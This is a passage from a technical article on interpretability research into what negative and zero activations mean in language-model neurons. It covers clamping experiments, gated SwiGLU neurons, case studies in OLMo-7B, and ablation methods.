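The researchers tested grammar with two collections of sentence pairs. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one. A model is correct if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs covering 13 broad categories. TSE has about 350,000 pairs but tests only three kinds of dependency: agreement between subject and verb, reflexives such as "herself", and words such as "ever" that normally need a negative context.

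| Model and test | Unchanged | 1% Wasserstein | Matched perplexity | 1% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama, TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral, BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral, TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen, BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

On TSE, clamping the Wasserstein neurons left Llama and Mistral little better than guessing. The perplexity-matched control slightly improved their scores, so the drop isn't just a side effect of worse predictions. Scores on BLiMP fell much less, by about 4 points for Llama and 5 for Mistral, which suggests that the damage is concentrated in certain constructions. In Llama, clamping mainly affected subject-verb agreement and ellipsis (the omission of words that a reader can supply). The first layers were the most sensitive, and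 errors accumulated as the researchers clamped more layers.

On ordinary text, clamping the Wasserstein neurons made Llama worse than the perplexity-matched control at predicting auxiliary verbs, particles, punctuation and determiners such as "the", but not at predicting nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs.

Kong and colleagues gave the models eight multiple-choice tests of subjects such as science, common sense and reading comprehension to see whether other abilities declined as much. In Llama, clamping the Wasserstein neurons raised the average error by about 4 percentage points, compared with 11 for the perplexity-matched control. TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, was the only test on which clamping the Wasserstein neurons raised the error more than the control did. In Mistral, the average error rose by about 1 point for the Wasserstein neurons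 and 8 for the control.

Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation, meaning that one intervention mainly harms grammar and the other mainly harms everything else. That description fits Llama and Mistral well, but not Qwen. Qwen's average error on the eight tests rose by about 2 points in both conditions, and slightly more when the researchers clamped the Wasserstein neurons. Its BLiMP score also fell by about 2 points, so only TSE suggests a special link with grammar in Qwen. The researchers acknowledge that selectivity varies in degree between models.

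The 11-point rise in Llama's control also shows that the negative values of ordinary neurons have some use. Each neuron contributes little, but clamping more than a third of the neurons in every layer removes many of these contributions at once.

### Separating the sign from the size

Clamping removes both the minus sign and the size of a negative value. To separate the two, the researchers compared four changes to the output of the Wasserstein neurons:

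| Change | Output for negative z | Output for positive z | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp negatives | 0 | SiLU(z) | large rise in perplexity |
| Use ReLU for positives | SiLU(z) | z | very little change |
| Remove positives | SiLU(z) | 0 | more harm than clamping |
| Flip negatives | −SiLU(z) | SiLU(z) | most harm at 2% of neurons |

Removing the positive values did more damage than removing the negative ones, so even these neurons seem to carry most of their information in their positive values. Flipping the sign of the negative outputs in 2 percent of the neurons had the largest effect, raising perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277.

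Kong and colleagues conclude that the sign itself carries essential information. Flipping a value's sign preserves its size, so the overall magnitude of the layer's output, which later normalisation steps depend on, stays much the same. However, changing −0.2 to 0.2 moves an output twice as far as changing it to 0, so flipping should do more damage than clamping regardless of what the value means. Tripling the negative outputs would be a useful further control, because it moves −0.2 just as far in the other direction, to −0.6.

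We would also expect this result from any unit whose negative outputs the network uses. Training fits the later weights to the signs they normally receive, as it does with a tanh neuron's output weight, so reversing the signs without reversing the weights causes errors. This can happen even if the negative values don't mean the opposite of the positive ones.

### Function words at different depths below zero

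Negative values may help neurons separate similar inputs. Kong and colleagues examined neuron 5176 in an early layer of Pythia 1.4B. They grouped 2,000 random tokens from Wikipedia text into 1,000 pairs and looked for the pairs whose pre-activations differed most relative to the distance between their inputs. The top ten pairs consisted mostly of function words. In one pair, the neuron separated "for" from "the".

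In eight of these ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative, but one was much lower than the other. GELU preserves some of this difference. For example, if one word has a pre-activation of −0.75 and the other −3, the next layer receives −0.17 for the first and almost 0 for the second.

The neuron distinguishes two kinds of function word, prepositions such as "for" and determiners such as "the", without using zero as the dividing line. Under the sign assumption, both words would contain an opposing feature, and the word at −3 would contain more of it. But that word has the weaker output, and a preposition is neither the opposite of a determiner nor a stronger version of it.

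Other neurons in the same layer made similar distinctions. One separated "and" from various other tokens, another separated punctuation from words, and others picked out numerals or past-tense verbs. Each contrasts one category with the rest, and most grammatical categories have no opposite.

Pairs with two negative values were common across the network. The researchers selected the 5 percent of neurons with the highest mapping difficulty in each layer of Pythia 1.4B and examined the 100 most separated pairs out of 1,000 for each neuron. Both values were negative in at least 30 percent of these pairs in every layer but the first, while pairs with two positive values were comparatively rare. In the second layer, the share of pairs with two negative values was very small at the start of training and then rose quickly, so random starting weights don't explain why these pairs were common. As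 the neurons' distributions became less Gaussian over training, clamping their negative values caused more grammatical errors.

Llama relied less on this kind of separation. Its most separated pairs usually had one positive and one negative value, although pairs with two negative values were more common in early layers than in later ones. Clamping also did the most grammatical damage in the layers where pairs with two negative values were most common. Kong and colleagues treat this link as only suggestive, because clamping sets both values in such a pair to zero, which removes the difference between them. The correlation may therefore partly reflect how the intervention works.

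Mapping difficulty and Wasserstein distance both describe pre-activations, and differences between pre-activations can also exaggerate differences in what a neuron passes on. For example, −0.33 and −1.33 are one unit apart, yet GELU gives them the same output. The clamping experiments are stronger evidence because they measure what the model loses. They show that negative values have an effect, at least for these neurons, but they don't show that the values represent opposites.

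### Neurons that promote some tokens and suppress others

GPT-2 does contain neurons with opposite effects on two groups of tokens, but the opposition lies in their output weights. Gurnee and colleagues estimated each neuron's direct effect on the model's next-token prediction by combining its output weights u with the model's final weight matrix W:

effect on token scores = W · u

The result has one number for every token in the vocabulary, showing how much that token's score rises or falls when the neuron's activation increases by 1. This is an approximation, since it leaves out the neuron's influence on later layers. The researchers found three patterns:

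- Prediction neurons raise the scores of a small set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050.
- Suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set, for example tokens containing an opening parenthesis.
- Partition neurons divide most of the vocabulary into two groups and raise one while lowering the other.

The partition neuron they give as an example raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of those that don't. In GPT-2, a leading space usually marks the start of a new word, so the neuron helps determine whether the current word continues. These two outcomes are alternatives, but a single positive activation promotes one and suppresses the other.

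Suppose the neuron's effect per unit of activation is +0.5 on tokens with a leading space and −0.5 on the rest. An activation of 2 widens the gap between the two groups by 2 points. A negative activation narrows the gap by at most 0.17 points, because GELU's minimum is −0.17. The neuron can therefore widen the gap much more than it can narrow it.

The split into raised and lowered scores depends partly on where the researchers set zero. Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so Gurnee and colleagues shifted the weights to make the average effect zero. A neuron that raised half the tokens' scores by 1 and left the others alone would then appear as +0.5 and −0.5. Either way, the neuron makes the first half of the tokens more likely and therefore the other half less likely, by the same amounts.

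Suppression neurons also show that a neuron's effect can be a misleading guide to what its activation means. A neuron that lowers the scores of year tokens activates far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and keep the model from becoming overconfident.

GPT-2 can use two neurons to produce strong effects in opposite directions. Gurnee and colleagues found one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium and another in the layer before it with nearly opposite output weights (cosine similarity −0.886). Fixing the first at higher activations made the model's next-token predictions less certain, while doing the same with the second made them more certain. In some cases, raising the first neuron's activation had the reverse effect, so the mechanism may be more complicated. Still, the pair resembles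 the opposite edge filters in AlexNet, in that each neuron uses positive activations for one of the two directions.

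## The sign of a gated neuron in current language models

Unlike the GELU neurons of GPT-2, the gated neurons in the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo models can have large negative activations. It is harder than it was for tanh units to tell whether positive and negative activations represent opposing features, because a gated neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and its sign depends on both.

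### Two weighted sums and their product

A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, w_gate and w_in, and computes a weighted sum with each:

x_gate = w_gate · x

x_in = w_in · x

Here x is the residual stream after a normalisation step. In SwiGLU, the version that most of these models use, the activation is

a = Swish(x_gate) · x_in

and the neuron adds a · w_out to the residual stream, where w_out stands for its output weights. Swish here is the same function as SiLU. The Gemma models use GELU instead, which produces the same pattern of signs.

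The gate is open when x_gate is positive and closed otherwise. A closed gate still passes on a small negative value, which gives four combinations of signs:

| x_gate | SiLU(x_gate) | x_in | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.5 | 2.64 |
| 2 | 1.76 | −1.5 | −2.64 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 1.5 | −0.40 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −1.5 | 0.40 |

A negative activation can therefore come from an open gate with a negative linear input or from a closed gate with a positive one. A positive activation can come from an open gate with a positive linear input or from a closed gate with a negative one. Nothing passed to the next layer distinguishes the two cases. For example, an open gate of 2 with a linear input of −0.229 also gives an activation of about −0.40, so the neuron adds the same vector to the stream as it does in the third row.

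The size of the activation gives some indication of which case applies, because a closed gate multiplies the linear input x_in by at most 0.28 in magnitude, while an open gate has no upper limit. But x_in has no limit either, so a closed gate can still produce an activation of −2 if x_in is above about 7.

### Which signs are a convention

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged:

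SiLU(x_gate) · (−x_in) · (−w_out) = SiLU(x_gate) · x_in · w_out

The argument for tanh units also applies here, but only to one of the two branches. So the statement "this neuron's activation is negative for legal texts" is uninformative without the neuron's output weights. A description that takes them into account would be "for legal texts, this neuron adds a vector that makes the word 'court' more likely".

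The gate's sign cannot be reversed in the same way. Reversing w_gate changes an x_gate of 2 to −2 and the SiLU output from 1.76 to −0.24. Reversing other weights cannot compensate, because the output has changed in size as well as sign. Whether a gate is open or closed is therefore a fact about the network, unlike the sign of the linear input, which is an arbitrary convention.

Two papers report opposite signs for the same neuron, neuron 9634 in layer 31 of OLMo-7B. Gerstner and Schütze's 2025 paper gives its highest activation as 5.12 and its lowest as −3.48. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool that lists texts by sign combination, gives 3.48 and −5.12. A text in which "often" follows "door" has the lowest activation in the earlier paper and the highest in the later one. Both papers are correct, and the signs probably changed during a preprocessing step for the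 weights that the later paper mentions.

Gurnee and colleagues distinguished neurons in GPT-2 that promote a set of tokens from neurons that suppress one. This distinction is less clear for gated neurons, because a gated neuron's activation can take either sign, so the same neuron can promote or suppress tokens depending on the input. To sort gated neurons into the two groups, Gerstner and Schütze had to guess each neuron's usual sign from the similarity of w_gate and w_in, a guess they call not very trustworthy.

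### Reversing the input doesn't reverse the sign

Suppose an input x gives a gated neuron without biases, like those in OLMo, an x_gate of 2 and an x_in of 1.5. The opposite input, −x, gives −2 and −1.5. The activation is 2.64 for x and about 0.36 for −x, so both are positive. Whatever the starting values, reversing the input leaves the sign of the activation unchanged, because it reverses the sign of both factors in the product.

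This poses a problem for the sign assumption. If two opposing features lay in exactly opposite directions and nothing else affected the neuron, they could never give it activations of opposite sign. The same two features would always produce opposite signs in a tanh unit without a bias.

In practice a text contains many features at once, so the assumption may still hold in some texts. For example, a neuron's gate might open for product reviews while its linear input measures sentiment. If the gate stays at 2, praise with a linear input of 1.5 gives an activation of 2.64, criticism at −1.5 gives −2.64, and a neutral review gives 0. All three claims then hold, but only within reviews. In other texts, if the gate is at −1, the signs are reversed, and praise gives −0.40 and criticism 0.40.

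Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked at which input directions produce strong activations of each sign. When the gate is wide open, SiLU(x_gate) is close to x_gate, so

a ≈ x_gate · x_in

If w_gate and w_in are equally long, then among inputs of a given length that open the gate, this product is highest along w_gate + w_in and lowest along w_gate − w_in. These two directions are at right angles, so the inputs that produce the strongest positive and negative activations are about as unrelated as possible. The resulting outputs point in exactly opposite directions, because the neuron adds w_out when its activation is positive and subtracts it when its activation is negative.

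For this reason Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign. They found some support for this in transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what a layer computes. In the later layers of several language models, more than half of feature activations came from features whose weights closely matched a single neuron. In one transcoder with 262,000 features, a matched neuron typically had two such features, one for each sign.

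Finding two matching features is unsurprising, since one-sided features have to come in pairs to cover both signs. Their directions are better evidence that the two signs are not ends of one scale. If they were, the features would read opposite directions from the residual stream, but they read directions roughly at right angles. The match is strongest for large activations, and the approximation breaks down when the gate is near zero or closed.

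### Neurons that strengthen or weaken what they read

Because the sign of the activation is partly a convention, Gerstner and Schütze instead classify neurons by the cosine similarity between their input and output weights. Reversing w_in and w_out together doesn't change the similarity between them, so the sign of that similarity has a fixed meaning. The reversal does change the sign of the similarity between w_gate and w_out, so only the size of that similarity matters.

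What the similarity means can be worked out from the formula for the activation. The neuron adds a · w_out to the stream, which changes the amount of the w_in direction there by

SiLU(x_gate) · x_in · (w_in · w_out)

If SiLU(x_gate) and w_in · w_out have the same sign, the change has the same sign as x_in, so the neuron strengthens what it read, and if their signs differ, the neuron weakens what it read.

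| | w_in and w_out similar | w_in and w_out opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Gate open | strengthens | weakens |
| Gate closed | weakens slightly | strengthens slightly |

The table doesn't include the sign of the activation. When its gate is open, a neuron in the left column adds "review" to a stream that already points towards "review" and subtracts it from one that points away. The activation is positive in one case and negative in the other, but in both cases the neuron pushes the stream further in the direction it already points.

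Gerstner and Schütze call neurons in the left column enrichment neurons and those in the right column depletion neurons, provided the cosine similarity is above 0.5 or below −0.5. They add the word "conditional" if w_gate points in a largely different direction from w_out, so that one concept opens the gate and the neuron acts on another. A proportional change neuron has output weights along the gate direction instead of the w_in direction. When its gate is open, the linear input determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output weights, and how much. The output weights of an orthogonal output neuron resemble neither set of input weights.

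In OLMo-7B, about 55 percent of the 352,256 neurons are orthogonal output neurons and about 35 percent are conditional enrichment neurons. Across the 12 models studied, w_gate and w_in are nearly perpendicular in most neurons, which allows strong activations of both signs.

Conditional enrichment neurons are the best candidates for the sign assumption, since their gate can respond to a context while their linear input measures a scale. But the researchers' example is a neuron that reads the direction for "review" as the next word, and they explain "minus review" as the information that "review" is not the next word. This is the absence of a feature rather than an opposite one, and under the sign assumption, zero would represent it.

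Weights at right angles can also serve a single concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. For example, w_gate = (1, 0) and w_in = (0, 1) both have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with a concept in the direction (1, 1). The neuron has a large positive activation only if both sums are positive, which makes it more selective than a single sum. A strong negative activation then means that the gate's sum was positive, indicating the concept, but the linear input's sum was negative.

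Neuron 8607 in layer 25 may work this way. All three of its weight vectors relate to cities, and it responds to "Paris". When the gate opens but the linear input is negative, the neuron promotes related meanings that aren't cities. This would suit a sentence where "Paris" stands for the French government, which is a rival meaning of the word rather than the opposite of a city. The researchers describe this explanation as possible and based it mainly on a quick look at the weights.

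### "Review", "when" and "again" in OLMo-7B

Gerstner and Schütze studied one neuron of each class in OLMo-7B in detail. They chose neurons whose output weights strongly affect a small set of words, listed the words closest to each weight vector, and searched 20 million tokens of the model's training data for the texts with the strongest positive and negative activations. Each neuron's number starts with its layer, counted from 0 to 31.

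| Neuron | Word | Class | Similarity of w_gate and w_in | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | review | enrichment | 0.53 | 13.75 | −2.25 |
| 28.9766 | well | conditional enrichment | 0.48 | 18.63 | −3.66 |
| 29.10900 | these | conditional depletion | 0.50 | 12.79 | −2.18 |
| 29.4180 | there | orthogonal output | −0.03 | 14.41 | −2.31 |
| 30.10972 | when | proportional change | −0.45 | 2.67 | −6.14 |
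| 31.9634 | again | depletion | −0.72 | 5.12 | −3.48 |

In four of the six, the highest activation is more than five times the size of the lowest. Gerstner and Schütze observe that many neurons reach much larger values with one sign than with the other, and that the larger side is often easier to interpret.

The similarity between w_gate and w_in helps explain the imbalance. If the two were identical, the activation would be x_in² · σ(x_in), which is never negative, and if they were exact opposites, it would never be positive. Partial similarity should make one sign stronger without ruling out the other. The larger side has the predicted sign in four of the five neurons where the similarity isn't close to zero, and neuron 31.9634 is the exception.

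Neuron 28.4737 is the simplest case. Its activation is high when the stream already points towards "review", for instance on the line break after the description of an e-book, and it then makes "review" more likely. Its lowest activation occurred just before "post" in "The answer's at the bottom of this post". A negative activation makes "review" less likely, which is sensible there, but nothing in the sentence is the opposite of a review. The sign assumption therefore fits this neuron's positive activations well, but not its negative ones.

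For neuron 30.10972, the negative side carries the feature. Its output weights point away from "when", so a negative activation makes "when" more likely. Judging by the weights, the activation is negative if "when" is missing from the residual stream and words about timing or dates are present. If the timing words are missing too, the activation is positive and makes "when" even less likely. Many of the neuron's most negative activations occurred on the word "at" where "at once" would fit. The researchers suspect that these texts were machine-written paraphrases in which a synonym had replaced "once", and that the model had learned to expect "at when" from similar texts.

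Someone who read only this neuron's highest-activating texts would miss its main use. Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out would turn −6.14 into 6.14 and make the same neuron look like an ordinary detector of contexts for "when".

Positive values can also be misleading. Neuron 29.10900's activation is largest when both of its input sums indicate that "these" is missing from the stream and that words such as "nowadays" are likely. The neuron then promotes "these", perhaps as the start of "these days". Its high value comes partly from the absence of a concept in the input, as with the encoded absences in image classifiers.

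### Two kinds of negative value in one neuron

Neuron 31.9634 shows how much the sign of the activation can hide. Its output weights point away from "again", so positive activations make the word less likely and negative ones make it more likely. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze sorted its activations into the four combinations. The table describes their results with the signs of the 2025 paper:

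| Gate | Linear input | Activation | What the texts have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | positive | up to 5.12 | the next word is often "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| Open | negative | down to −3.48 | no obvious pattern |
| Closed | positive | down to −1.58 | "again" is often the next word, or would fit |
| Closed | negative | positive | no obvious pattern |

The strongest negative activations have no obvious connection to "again". The weaker ones do, and many occur on "once", where "again" would be a natural next word. In those texts the stream already points towards "again", which closes the gate slightly and makes the linear input positive. The activation is then negative, and the neuron reinforces "again". This is the bottom right case in the table of strengthening and weakening, where a closed gate reverses the effect of a depletion neuron.

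A ranking by activation would put these texts below the unrelated ones, even though w_in must have picked up a strong signal in them. SiLU never falls below −0.28, so an activation of −1.58 requires a linear input of at least 5.7.

The 2025 paper suggests that superposition sometimes makes the stream point away from "again" by accident, and that the strong negative activations correct this. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why the texts share no theme. If it is right, the negative values respond to interference and don't require an opposing feature to be present.

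The weights also did not reliably predict how often each sign occurs. Because w_gate and w_in point in roughly opposite directions, the researchers expected the activation to be negative most of the time, but 67.7 percent of the neuron's activations came from an open gate with a positive linear input, which makes the activation positive. Such predictions assume that inputs are spread evenly around zero and can fail if most inputs share a common component.

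These cases show what a gated neuron can do, but not how common such behavior is. Gerstner and Schütze say they picked neurons they expected to be interpretable, all of them in the last few layers. Enrichment and depletion neurons, the classes that the "review" and "again" examples belong to, together make up only about 0.3 percent of the neurons in OLMo-7B. The researchers based their interpretations on weights and example texts and did no ablations, so it isn't known whether OLMo would predict "again" less often without the small negative values of neuron 31.9634.

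### What closed gates do across a whole model

Later experiments tested closed gates by changing them. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) ran each layer of ten gated models with and without what the previous layer had just added to the stream. In all ten models, the layer's neurons responded to the addition by removing part of it.

Most of this came from neurons with closed gates. Between 62 and 83 percent of gates were closed at any given token, and in the middle layers most neurons had input and output weights that pointed in broadly the same direction. With its gate closed, such a neuron subtracts a little of whatever it reads. Neurons in this state accounted for 71 to 140 percent of the total reduction. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because open neurons of the same kind pushed the other way.)

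The reduction was nonspecific. The neurons opposed the previous layer's addition at another token as much or slightly more. They reduced anything written into the stream by 15 to 46 percent on average over directions, although they amplified between a fifth and a third of individual directions.

This suggests a simple explanation for many small negative activations. When the gate is closed and the linear input is positive, the activation is negative, and a typical neuron then slightly shrinks a direction that is present. A negative value therefore need not indicate an opposing feature. However, the measurements are averages over directions, so they don't rule out that some neurons use closed gates for particular features, as the "again" neuron seems to.

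To test the cause, Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for a further 249 million tokens while gradually reducing the output of closed gates to zero. The neurons stopped opposing the previous layer's additions, but continued to do so in a control model that had the same extra training with normal gates. The modified model predicted text less accurately, with perplexity about 18 percent higher than the control's, though the gap was still narrowing when training ended. Small models trained without closed-gate values from the start did as well as normal ones.

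Removing these values from trained models, without further training, broke all ten models. Removing a matching amount of open-gate output broke them too, so this doesn't show that closed gates are especially important. Kong and colleagues' clamping experiments are more selective because they changed only a few neurons and compared them with others.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan also cite a follow-up by Gerstner and colleagues, *Weakening neurons* (2026), which reports that neurons with opposed input and output weights have a strong effect when their gates are negative. The "again" neuron belongs to this group, so its behavior may be more common than the 2025 case study could show.

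Large activations depend on the positive side of the gate. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (Ge, Yang and Nie, 2026) measured this in a SwiGLU model with 30 million parameters. About 5 percent of the model's gate sums were above 0.88, but these produced 55 percent of the total squared activation. Suppressing the gate's large positive values made the trained model worse in every test.

All of these interventions act on the gate, so they affect activations of both signs. Setting a closed gate's output to zero removes both the −0.40 and the 0.40 in the table of four combinations, and limiting an open gate shrinks both 2.64 and −2.64. The interventions are good evidence that the state of the gate matters, but they can't isolate what a gated neuron's negative activations contribute.

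## What a value of zero means

Setting a closed gate's output to zero looks like a clean way to remove it, because zero seems to be the natural value for "nothing". Under the sign assumption, zero also describes the input, which contains neither the feature nor its opposite. In fact, "the neuron was at zero" can mean at least four things:

- No contribution: the neuron adds nothing to the next layer.
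- No evidence: the input contains nothing that the neuron responds to.
- A typical value: the neuron is where it is for most inputs.
- A balance: the input contains evidence for the feature and evidence against it, and the two cancel.

Only the first follows from the arithmetic, since zero times any output weights is zero. The other three are claims about the inputs, and each needs data to support it.

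A neuron that outputs zero adds nothing to the next layer's sums, but those sums can still differ from their usual values as a result. If a neuron outputs 3 for nearly every input, training fits the next layer's biases to that steady amount. An output of 0 then moves the sums as far from their usual values as an output of 6 would, in the opposite direction.

### One neuron, several zeros

Take a neuron that detects feature a, is suppressed by feature b and has a bias of −0.5:

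z = 2a − 3b − 0.5

Each feature has a strength between 0 and 1. The table gives the neuron's output with ReLU and, for comparison, with GELU.

| Input | Pre-activation | ReLU output | GELU output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a alone | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.40 |
| Neither | −0.5 | 0 | −0.154 |
| Both | −1.5 | 0 | −0.100 |
| b alone | −3.5 | 0 | −0.001 |
| Faint a (0.2) | −0.1 | 0 | −0.046 |
| a with a weaker b (0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

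With ReLU, five of the six inputs give 0, and three of those five contain a. The next layer can't tell the five apart through this neuron. Their pre-activations differ, but not in the way the sign assumption predicts. The pre-activation is −0.5 when both features are missing, and the only input in the table with a pre-activation of exactly 0 contains both features.

The bias sets how much evidence it takes to activate the neuron. Here a must be stronger than 0.25 before the ReLU output rises above 0, so a zero may only mean that a was too weak. With a bias of +0.5, the neuron would output 0.5 when neither feature is present and would encode the absence of b, like the positive-bias neuron that Hesse and colleagues describe.

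The bias also affects how often a neuron outputs zero. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) proves that, with random starting weights, a negative bias makes a ReLU neuron more likely to be inactive and a positive bias makes it less likely. If a neuron often outputs zero, the cause may therefore be a low bias as much as a rare feature.

Cancellation is common in real language models. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small architecture and counted how many earlier components account for 90 percent of a neuron's input. The count was about a dozen if positive and negative contributions could offset each other, and many thousands if every contribution counted by its size. A typical pre-activation is therefore the small remainder left after much larger positive and negative contributions cancel, and a value near zero doesn't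 show that the neuron received little input.

Not all of this is evidence for or against a feature. Oskin attributes most of the cancellation at the model's output to carrying the residual stream from layer to layer and keeping it organised. Interference from superposition would produce a similar mixture of positive and negative contributions.

### Moving the zero point

A researcher can change which inputs give a neuron a value of zero without changing what the network does. Suppose a neuron with activation h and output weights u feeds a layer with biases c. For any constant m,

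h·u + c = (h − m)·u + (c + m·u)

On the right-hand side, the neuron's values are all lower by m, and the next layer's biases make up the difference. If m is the neuron's average activation, a value of zero now means that the original activation was average. A ReLU neuron that outputs 0 for most texts and 3 for a few, with an average of 1, would then output −1 and 2. Both versions of the network give the same answers, but the shifted neuron is negative for most texts.

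*Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021), a proof about the difficulty of training, uses the same step to remove every bias from a layer of units without activation functions. It notes that the step may fail for other functions. With ReLU, subtracting m before the function changes which inputs produce a nonzero output, so m has to be subtracted afterwards.

Normalisation moves the zero point too. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, often sits between the weighted sum and the activation function and computes

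z′ = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the average and the spread of z over the training data, and γ and β are learned. If μ = 5, σ = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0, a weighted sum of 3 becomes −1, and ReLU turns it into 0. Before normalisation the neuron looks positive for this image, and afterwards it looks negative. A normalised value of 0 belongs to an image with a sum of 5, so in this case zero means "average" by construction.

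After training, engineers often fold the normalisation into the neuron by multiplying its weights by γ/σ and replacing its bias b with γ(b − μ)/σ + β. The network's outputs stay the same, but the weighted sum for the image above changes from 3 to −1. The sign of "the pre-activation" therefore depends on which version of the network a researcher reads it from. The normalisation in Llama models only rescales its input, without subtracting a mean, so folding in its learned scale does not shift the zero point.

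### Near zero with smooth and gated neurons

In the GELU column of the table, the input with neither feature gives −0.154, close to GELU's minimum. The input with b alone, the strongest evidence against a, gives −0.001. Someone who read outputs near zero as "nothing relevant here" would apply that label to the input with b alone instead of the input with neither feature.

With GELU and SiLU, an activation near zero can come from a pre-activation that is either near zero or strongly negative, because both functions dip below zero for moderately negative inputs and return toward zero for strongly negative ones. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by checking the pre-activation, but the next layer receives only the activation.

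In a gated neuron, an output near zero has another possible source, because a product is small if either factor is small. The neuron whose gate opens for product reviews and whose linear input measures sentiment could reach zero in several ways:

| Text | Gate sum | Linear input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral review | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Praise in a text that is only slightly like a review | 0 | 7 | 0 |
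| Praise in a recipe | −10 | 3 | about −0.001 |

Only the neutral review's zero fits the sign assumption. The other two texts contain praise, but the gate blocks it. To interpret a zero from a gated neuron, a researcher has to record both sums, just as with the four sign combinations.

A gated neuron's working range also extends below zero. When Oskin traced predictions in models with gated neurons, nearly half of the components that carried a prediction had negative activations.

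### What counts as removing a neuron

Ablating a neuron requires choosing a zero point, because the network can't run without some value for that neuron. Researchers use four replacements. Suppose a neuron outputs 7 for the 10 percent of texts that mention a court and 2 for all others, so its average is 2.5.

| Method | Replacement | Change for other texts | Change for court texts |
|---|---|---|---|
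| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | −7 |
| Mean ablation | 2.5 | +0.5 | −4.5 |
| Resampling | the value from another text, usually 2 | usually 0, sometimes +5 | usually −5, sometimes 0 |
| Peak ablation | the most common value, 2 | 0 | −5 |

Zero ablation represents a neuron's absence by setting its activation to zero, so that it contributes nothing. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation instead, even if, as here, the neuron never takes that value. Resampling uses an activation that the neuron produced on unrelated text. Peak ablation uses the neuron's most common activation, on the assumption that this is its resting state.

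*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The value of 7 on a court text, for example, is an average of 2.5 plus a deviation of 4.5. A neuron that always outputs 2 has no deviation, so it would look useless under mean ablation, even though the network may depend on the constant 2 as it would on a bias.

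The information that mean ablation and resampling remove also depends on the collection of texts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that both methods delete information that varies across the collection and keep information that is constant. In a collection of only court reports, the example neuron always outputs 7, so neither method would change its output.

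One argument against zero ablation is that the component may rarely or never output zero when the network runs normally. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that an unusual zero can itself act as a strong signal. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this effect "spoofing" and distinguish it from "deletion", the loss of information about the input. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that least damages the model's predictions. Any constant removes all the component's information about the current input, so they attribute any extra damage from another constant to spoofing.

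They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. For the median component, the best constant did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. On that measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from the inserted zero. But the components were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, whose outputs are long lists of numbers, so an optimiser has far more options for finding a harmless replacement than it would with one neuron's value.

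### Replacing neurons with their most common value

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) introduced peak ablation and compared it with the other three methods on individual neurons. They hypothesized that a neuron has a default value, usually zero, and moves away from it when a relevant feature appears. Ablation would then do harm by removing the information in those movements and, if the replacement value is far from the default, by adding noise.

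Pochinkov and colleagues studied neurons in attention layers, which are the entries of the weighted averages that attention heads compute over tokens. They chose these neurons for having no activation function. Most had values spread symmetrically around zero. A minority didn't, including one whose distribution had two peaks, neither at zero.

To find a neuron's peak, the researchers sorted its values into narrow bins and took the middle of the fullest bin. For resampling, they used values from random characters, random tokens or generated text for the language models, and from random pixels for the vision model. They then ablated randomly chosen neurons, 10 percent more at each step, until none were left, and repeated this with three random selections.

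The four models were OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B, which predict the next token; RoBERTa Large, which fills in hidden tokens; and ViT Base, which classifies images. The language models processed 100,000 tokens of text, and ViT classified 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the best of the resampling variants in the last column.

| Model and share ablated | Unchanged | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampling |
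|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 50% | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 29.9 |
| Mistral, 50% | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 27.0 |
| RoBERTa, 50% | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 24.8 |
| ViT, 50% | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |
| OPT, 90% | 55.1 | 12.8 | 12.6 | 11.1 | 7.4 |
| Mistral, 90% | 60.1 | 11.7 | 10.8 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
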